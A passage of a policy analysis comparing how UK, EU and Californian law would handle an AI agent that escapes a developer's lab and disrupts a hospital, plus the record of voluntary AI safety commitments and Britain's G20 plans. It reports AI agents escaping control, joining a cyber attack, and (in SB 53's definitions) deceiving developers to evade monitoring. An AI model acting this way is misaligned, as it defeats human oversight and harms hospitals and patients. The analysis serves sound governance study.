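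Parliamentarians have proposed emergency powers. Eleven MPs supported Alex Sobel's "kill switch" amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, but could challenge a shutdown order in the High Court. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Neither proposal would help much with an incident in Manchester if the agent were running on computers in Oregon.

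The fines would also fall on the victim rather than the developer. Under the present regulations, a regulator can fine the hospital up to £17 million if it failed to protect its systems properly. The bill would raise the limit for serious breaches to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this developer, 4 per cent would be $800 million, more than the maximum under the EU AI Act, but the developer is outside the bill's scope in this case.

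Data protection law is more promising. If the agent copied patients' records, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could investigate, and it can already fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports the ICO's warning that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance", but the ICO was addressing organisations that choose to use agents. It would first have to establish that British law covered an American developer whose agent took the records by accident, which the developer would probably contest. If the agent only blocked access to a scheduling system, there might be no case.

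A near miss might go unreported. As Miller complained, the bill lets companies decide whether to disclose near misses with their own agents, so a developer that caught its agent escaping would not have to tell anyone. It is less clear whether the hospital would have to report an agent that staff found and removed before it disrupted anything, because the 24-hour rule is for serious attacks and this might not count as one.

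The government is preparing one other reporting duty. On 3 December it announced that medium and large private organisations would have to report ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand money. This duty, too, would fall on victims under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, and it would not cover an attack by an agent that asked for no ransom.

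Even the 24-hour rule may not apply for some time. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government will introduce the new duties in stages and consult on technical thresholds. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a website for compliance staff, forecasts little practical effect before about 2028.

### Lyon

If the hospital is in Lyon, the developer itself has a duty to report. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to tell the AI Office about a serious incident "without undue delay", and national authorities too where appropriate. The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for signatories, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

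- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cyber security breach, including an attack by the model or the theft of its parameters
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Lyon hospital recovers after three days, so the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The five-day deadline would then be the most likely one to apply. The developer would update its report at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

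It is sensible to start the deadline when the company learns of the incident, since nobody can report what they don't know, but this rewards a company that is slow to notice. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its own agents. With the same delay in Lyon, a five-day deadline would give the AI Office its first report on the twelfth day. The hospital's own report matters because it could arrive sooner, though only the developer can explain what its agent was doing there. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cyber security law, gives hospitals 24 hours to send a first warning, although France missed the 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

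The Commission can then use powers that no British authority has over the developer:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand the model's safety documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or investigate a systemic risk directly. It can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to help.
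3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 93, the Commission requests these measures and can fine a company that ignores a request. It needs a completed evaluation before it can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a restriction or recall, which suggests that the Commission could act on those faster. It would still have to justify the measure as necessary and appropriate, and the EU's Court of Justice could overturn it.

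Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer the maximum is about $600 million. The Commission can fine the developer for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to the model or ignoring an order under Article 93. The developer could face a separate fine under EU data protection law if the agent had taken patients' records. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists several other EU laws that can apply to agents, depending on what they do and who uses them.

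This assumes the developer had already put the model on the EU market. The Act exempts research and development before that point. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory by accident is not part of a deliberate real-world test. If the Lyon agent ran on an unreleased model, the developer could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission, and there would be no product to recall. The Code's commitments to manage risk during development would support the opposite view, but the Commission can't fine a company for breaking the Code alone. Since Narayan traced all the summer's incidents to tests or development work, this may be the most important gap in the EU's rules.

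EU rules only partly cover near misses. If the Lyon hospital blocked the agent before it did any damage, the developer would not normally have a serious incident to report. A signatory to the Code might still have to report a serious security breach, and might have to review its safety framework because of the near miss. Signatories are also expected to include relevant data on near misses when they report a later serious incident, but by then the data is much less useful as a warning.

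### Sacramento

In Sacramento the developer might have nothing to report, because no patient came to harm. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines as one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
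- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A three-day outage without injuries meets neither of the conditions about death or injury, and it falls far short of the law's thresholds for a catastrophe. The only remaining condition is deception. The developer might have to report the incident if the agent had hidden its activity from the company's monitoring, but not if the company had designed the test to bring out that behaviour.

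If a patient had been injured, the developer would have 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police. The Sacramento hospital could also report the incident to the state, because California accepts reports from members of the public. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

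SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has no geographical limit. If the Manchester outage injured a patient, the developer would apparently have to report it to California officials, even though it had no duty to tell the UK government. California can pass such reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

SB 53 does not give officials the right to inspect the model. The state's attorney general could demand documents while investigating a breach of the law, and the Federal Trade Commission could do the same in a consumer protection case. A company that had signed a testing agreement with CAISI might also let federal experts examine the model.

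SB 53 gives no Californian official the power to withdraw the model. The federal government came closest to such a power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. It could try export controls again, but they restrict foreign access and so are poorly suited to an accident in Sacramento involving an American company and hospital. Members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, but it has not become law.

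The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas the EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of turnover. The state penalties might embarrass the developer, but it could treat them as a minor cost.

Private lawsuits could cost the developer far more. The Sacramento hospital could sue for negligence to recover the cost of three days' disruption, and injured patients could sue as well. British and French courts can also award damages. Criminal law is less useful, since the main hacking offences in Britain and the United States require proof of what a person intended or knew, and the developer's staff did not mean to attack a hospital.

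Developers in California have one reporting duty that can apply before any damage occurs. If a model deceived its developer and broke the developer's controls in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely, the developer must report it, even if the model never left the developer's own systems. The condition is narrow, but it covers the kind of warning that Miller thinks Britain is missing.

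### The answers side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026 if no patient comes to harm. Italics mark rules that were not yet in force.

| | Manchester | Lyon | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report, to whom and by when? | The hospital, to its regulator, within 72 hours; *24 hours under the bill, and also to the NCSC*. The developer has no duty | The developer, to the AI Office, without undue delay; probably within 5 days under the Code. The hospital reports separately | Perhaps nobody under AI law. If the model had deceived the developer, it might have 15 days to tell the state; *72 hours in New York from January 2027* |
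| Who can demand documents or access to the model? | No authority has a clear power over the developer; *the AI clause may give ministers a right to information* | The Commission can demand both | The attorney general or the FTC can seek documents in an investigation; access to the model is voluntary |
| Who can order the model restricted or withdrawn? | Nobody | The Commission, if the model is on the EU market | Nobody under state law; the Commerce Department could try export controls |
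| What is the largest fine for the developer? | None under cyber security law; up to $800 million under data protection law, if it applies | About $600 million under the AI Act | $1 million per violation; *$3 million for repeat violations in New York* |
| Must anyone report a near miss? | Not the developer; *perhaps the hospital* | Usually not, unless it was a serious security breach | Only if the model deceived its developer and raised the risk of catastrophe |

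Burnham asked developers to be "quick to report incidents", but in the Manchester case the law would set a reporting deadline only for the hospital. A regulator could fine the hospital for weak security but would have no comparable power over the company whose agent broke in. This falls well short of a solemn duty to mitigate the risks, although the bill would help the government find out about an attack sooner.

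Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president is misleading in a different way. The June export controls showed that his government can act quickly. But federal action depends more on officials' willingness to act than on the law, and a hospital in Sacramento can't predict whether they will act on its behalf. The rules that bind the developer come from California, and they are mild.

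Of the three, the EU has the powers that most closely match its rhetoric. But they are slow to use, and it is doubtful whether they apply when a developer is testing a model it has never sold. The Commission could use them to prevent the next incident, but it could hardly end this one. In all three jurisdictions, the outage would probably be over before any official had read a report from the developer.

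During those three days, only the developer could reliably turn the agent off. The NCSC's August guidance, described in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, advises organisations that use agents to keep an emergency shutdown so that they can "pull the plug". This is good advice, but a developer can use the shutdown only after detecting the escape. In July, about 700 agents joined an attack that lasted three days, and OpenAI didn't identify them until a week later.

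Britain could therefore close much of the gap without giving ministers their own off switch. It could require developers to report an escaped agent to the NCSC within a day of discovering it, whether or not it had done any damage, so that officials would know which hospitals to warn and whom to call. This duty would be difficult to enforce against a company with no British office. But it would place little burden on a careful developer, and it would address the failure that Narayan himself described in September.

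## Do binding rules work better than voluntary ones?

A law requiring developers to report escaped agents would improve on a voluntary promise only if it changed their behaviour. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, noted that there was hardly any evidence on how well voluntary or mandatory AI policies worked, because most were so new. Good evidence now shows that companies keep voluntary promises unevenly and withdraw some of them, but it is too early to tell whether AI laws do better. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, and California's SB 53 is less than a year old. Data protection law is older, and it has changed how developers train and release models in Europe, though with some drawbacks.

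### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. The number later rose to 20.

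AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to:

- assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds
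- publish a safety framework that covered all this before the Paris summit of February 2025

The companies could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained their reasons publicly. Nobody had the power to rule on whether they had kept their commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who later helped write the EU's Code of Practice, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

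The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. In its first survey after Seoul, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found only three developers with detailed frameworks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By late 2025 there were twelve, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They named six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight such signatories. The extra two are probably IBM and Samsung, whose documents appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

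The Seoul commitments probably led several companies to write a framework sooner than they would have otherwise. But the companies that ignored the deadline faced no penalty.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Three scorecards assess companies' safety commitments and practices. Wang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden White House from 2023, such as outside testing and securing model parameters. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk management group SaferAI, scored the text of the twelve safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies' overall safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

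| Scorecard | Companies | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what companies had published by the end of 2024 | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 65 weighted criteria, using the frameworks only | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Seven experts' grades across 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 | From F (xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) to C+ (Anthropic) |

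The White House scores partly measure how much a company publishes. Wang and colleagues gave a point only if they found public proof from the company itself, although the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. This matters most for the security of model parameters, where eleven companies scored zero, because a careful company has good reasons not to describe its defences. (The paper gives the average on this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure is consistent with eleven zeros and no full marks.) The best result, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate either and mostly got the points anyway.

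The commitments were also vague. The two people who scored each indicator agreed at first on only 76 per cent of the scores, partly because promises such as "advancing privacy" could be read in many ways. The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers.

The framework scores are low partly because SaferAI set a high standard, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so the youth of the field does not fully explain the low scores. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as a pause, which makes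 it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, but companies can act worse than their documents suggest. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its testing. An early draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 scored above the draft's threshold on cyber tests. The final version, published in August 2025, a month after Grok 4's release, dropped the thresholds.

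The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents, but its grades depend on the judgement of seven reviewers. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

Mistral's last place shows that the AI Act had not made Europe's top developer a leader in safety by June 2026, two months before enforcement began. The ranking may also understate Mistral's safety work, because the Code of Practice often doesn't require developers to publish their frameworks.

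### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

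The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from this that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

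The change has a reasonable defence. If the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from a less careful one. Anthropic also made the change openly, as the Seoul text requires. But companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't control, and that promise has no exception for companies that are behind their rivals. The defence is also an argument for binding rules, since a developer can stop without falling behind if its competitors have to stop too.

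SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the pledge, but it didn't prevent the change because it lets developers decide what to promise. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties. SaferAI scored the older, voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. TensorFeed, a site that follows the AI industry, reports that OpenAI similarly separated its legal compliance document from its voluntary policy in May 2026. If this becomes normal, a company's most ambitious promises may be in a document that California can't easily enforce, while the enforceable one contains little beyond the legal minimum.

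### What voluntary testing has achieved

Government testers have found flaws that developers then fixed. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two security holes that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. It also said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to changes.

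These are real improvements, and they didn't require a law. But although CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, it found the security holes only after the release, so customers were using a vulnerable product until then. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and a company has little reason to publicise a warning it ignored. Any developer has an interest in fixing a hole that lets strangers into customers' accounts, so these cases are weaker evidence of what happens when a fix would delay an important release.

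Almost six months after the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given AISI access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether it would make the commitments mandatory, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Access had improved by 2026, when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic still withheld Mythos 5.1 that September.

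Companies also decide for themselves when their own promises to test apply. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. For *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, and a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Most people would call the higher score a material increase in performance, although it does not measure danger. Under a voluntary framework, Google could decide for itself whether the update required new evaluations.

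### What has changed under the new laws

The clearest effect of the new laws so far is on the frameworks that AI companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws were at least part of the reason. But its reviewers thought these frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

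The leading companies didn't have to change much. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies SB 53 covers were "basically already doing these things". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code with companies' own documents. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant material in documents from at least five companies. This doesn't prove the companies followed those measures, but if a company already had a similar framework in 2024, the one it published in 2026 is weak evidence of a law's effect.

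The laws could therefore matter more by making it harder for the leading companies to backslide and by bringing in companies that never took part. There is little evidence yet on either effect. Anthropic's pledge disappeared under SB 53, as described above. In the EU, the AI Office was still pressing more than 30 companies about their training summaries a year after that duty began, though some of them may have only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027. Even so, a legal duty without active enforcement may not work much better than a voluntary one.

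SB 53 had an early test in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework requires for such models. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. Two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

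No court appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December. The dispute resembles the one over Deep Think, except that California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court. That could happen only after the release, though, and the penalty would be small. The case also gives other developers a reason to write less precise frameworks.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 on similar grounds. It compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and finds at best partial agreement, because the law secures "disclosure of intent" without verified compliance. The analysis came out ten days after the law took effect, so it assesses the law's text rather than any results.

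In Europe, the best evidence is in the model reports that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office. The AI Office could compare reports from before and after August 2026 to see whether the prospect of fines had improved them. Outside researchers can't make that comparison because signatories often don't have to publish the reports, even in summary.

### What data protection law has changed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept almost the same rules after it left the EU. It protects privacy and has little to do with biological weapons or loss of control, but it is binding, it carries large fines, and regulators have used it against frontier developers.

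In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on users' posts in both the UK and the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's main EU regulator, had requested the EU pause. Meta complied, but complained in ITPro's *Meta delays plans to train AI using European user data* of a "step backwards for European innovation". A year later, the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) claimed that the regulator's discussions with developers had led several of them to add safeguards before launching in the EU. The regulator has an interest in saying so, but Meta's pause supports the claim. None of the AI-specific laws has yet produced such a clear case of a developer changing course.

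### What the rules cost in delayed models

The main study of the drawbacks of binding rules is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK as soon as it reached the United States. If it did not, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

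Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. These 68 cases apparently count a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and the use of personal data in training. In nine others, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Models that handle images, sound or video were affected more than text models. Meta had the most delays, with about 26 per cent of its releases affected in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

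GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for just the last ten months of the period and were not enforced. The British figure of 7 per cent is more informative. Britain has no frontier AI law, so the figure is roughly what a country can expect from its data protection law and companies' ordinary commercial reasons. Smith cited it without mentioning these causes. Ministers can learn very little from it about how much delay a safety law would cause.

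The delays also seem to have been less serious than one might infer from the percentages. Britain never had to wait for the strongest model of the time, as measured by an index that combines many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although developers there could use the model from the start. Delays became rarer over the years, and publicly released models had none in the first five months of 2026. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle, since export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

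GovAI has not put the study through formal peer review, and companies don't always give their real reasons for a delay. The study covers only four American companies, so it can't show how often Chinese or smaller developers stayed away. It also measures delays but not what users gain from them. If a company spent two months adding privacy safeguards before a European launch, the study would count the delay but not the benefit to users. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), co-author John Lidiard says only that policymakers should consider delays as one factor when they design AI rules.

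The gap between Britain and the EU is useful for that purpose because the two have nearly the same data protection law. GovAI attributes the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, had already blamed the way Europe applies the GDPR rather than the regulation itself, and noted that Britain quickly decided Meta could train its models. If safety law works the same way, the government could reduce delays from a British duty to give AISI access by settling in advance what AISI may ask for and how long it may take.

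## Why is Britain seeking an international agreement, and will the others join?

A British law giving AISI access to frontier models would bind only developers that want British customers. A laboratory in California or Hangzhou could train a dangerous model without ever selling it in Britain, and an agent that escaped from that laboratory could still get into a British hospital's computer systems. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that countries should agree common principles before Britain passes more AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the summit he will host on 27 and 28 November 2027.

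### How much leverage Britain has

A government acting alone can only put pressure on foreign developers by threatening to close its own market to them. Britain has about 69 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a company that found the rules too troublesome would lose much less by staying out of Britain than by staying out of the EU. If the American and Chinese governments applied the same standards, a developer could not avoid them by skipping a British launch. The standards could also apply to models that companies use only for their own research, which product rules barely cover.

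The US government can also retaliate through trade. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a memorandum between the two governments that included joint work on AI standards. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Talks on the deal restarted early in 2026, but the two sides still disagreed about Britain's Digital Services Tax and online safety rules, and Washington had threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. A British law that mainly affected American AI companies could easily become part of the same dispute.

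The EU doesn't host most frontier developers either, but its rules still reach them because they sell there. Britain's AI market is the third-biggest in the world by some counts, though far behind those of the US and China, according to an opinion article in UnHerd (2026). That gives ministers some leverage, but how much depends on what they ask for. A company is unlikely to abandon British customers to avoid sending Britain a safety report that it already sends to the EU, but it might well leave if British officials could delay a release for months. Britain could therefore copy the reporting duties of the EU and California at little risk, but would find it much harder to impose a stricter rule alone.

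This weakens the case for putting the international agreement first. The Compact would be an agreement between governments, so Britain would probably need its own law to make developers comply. Burnham could reply that a law passed now might need rewriting in 2028, but duties to report incidents and give testers access would fit almost any agreement based on his four guardrails. British negotiators would also be more persuasive if Britain already imposed these duties.

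### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain has brought the US and China together on AI before. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the first AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. The signatories warned that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and said that developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They promised to study the risks together and to base their policies on those risks, while accepting that national approaches might differ. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, credit Britain with becoming a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety.

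The declaration was easy to sign because it set no thresholds or deadlines and created no body to check compliance. The next day, a group of governments agreed with the developers on model testing, but China was not among them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their testing institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members have since tested models together in several languages and compared their methods. The network continued after the change of president in Washington, but it too dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

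Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model had made other countries keen to learn from it. Britain planned to publish best practice for testing models at the institutes' meeting in July. This helps prepare for the Compact, since governments can hardly agree on a safety standard if their scientists measure danger differently. But the network of institutes can't make developers do anything, and China is not a member.

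In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, which committed countries to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). A spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about security. Vice President Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to the American reasons. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American companies.

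Britain complained that the statement included too little about security, while Vance objected to regulation itself. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, thought Britain's refusal to sign damaged its credibility. The refusal also gave China an easy reply to British calls for cooperation, because China had signed at both Bletchley and Paris.

| Initiative | UK | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
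| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network of testing institutes, from 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US-China AI dialogue, from September 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All four are members of the G20, which is a good reason for Burnham to try there.

### The plan for Manchester

Burnham began promoting the idea in September, when he went to New York for the UN General Assembly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was offering Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave MPs a more definite plan. The Prime Minister's Office said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 summit, which Trump will host in Miami in December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Negotiations would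 continue through 2027, and the leaders would agree the Compact in Manchester that November.

He admitted that the world could not wait that long to act, but the G20's schedule makes quick action difficult. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarises in Greek a Politico report based on interviews with officials, ministers and technology executives about the plan. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expected something very general in Miami, such as a speech, with detailed talks in 2027. The leaders were not due to hold a separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine was likely to dominate the summit. British officials planned to raise the four guardrails in private.

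According to the same report, some people in the government see two stages. The first would produce technical standards, many of them already under discussion, that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One person familiar with the talks compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", in which interested countries go ahead without waiting for the rest.

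Even the first stage may take longer than Burnham hopes. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, said full standards would take years to develop. Lord Clement-Jones thought the four guardrails needed a great deal of work. That may be because Burnham's team were still writing them the weekend before he announced them, according to another source who spoke to Politico. A Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. AISI's draft standards could partly address that complaint.

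By 4 December no official American, Chinese or EU response to the Compact appeared to be public. That day King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia present. The principles say that developers and the organisations that use their systems should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles were not designed to shape regulation. The event showed that Britain can still bring the leading companies together, although the principles they came to support will not be enforced.

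### What the others are doing

The US and China are talking about AI without Britain. Their officials held their first formal dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held new talks in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Each government is meant to use it to warn the other about threats from the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the talks.

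Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, which is also Burnham's first guardrail. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations. He gave no details, and the remark is hard to reconcile with almost everything else he has said on the subject.

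It is doubtful whether the new channel works yet. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* calls its status unclear and says Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. The rivalry has also continued. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Miami summit, where the most important conversation about AI may not include Burnham.

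The EU already has a law that it can offer as a template. EU rules can spread abroad when companies find it simpler to follow them everywhere, which scholars call the "Brussels effect". Most leading American developers have signed the Code of Practice, and what a developer learns from assessing a model for the AI Office also applies to the version it sells in Britain. The effect on other governments is harder to judge. California and South Korea also base duties on the computing power used in training, but both chose a higher threshold than the EU's.

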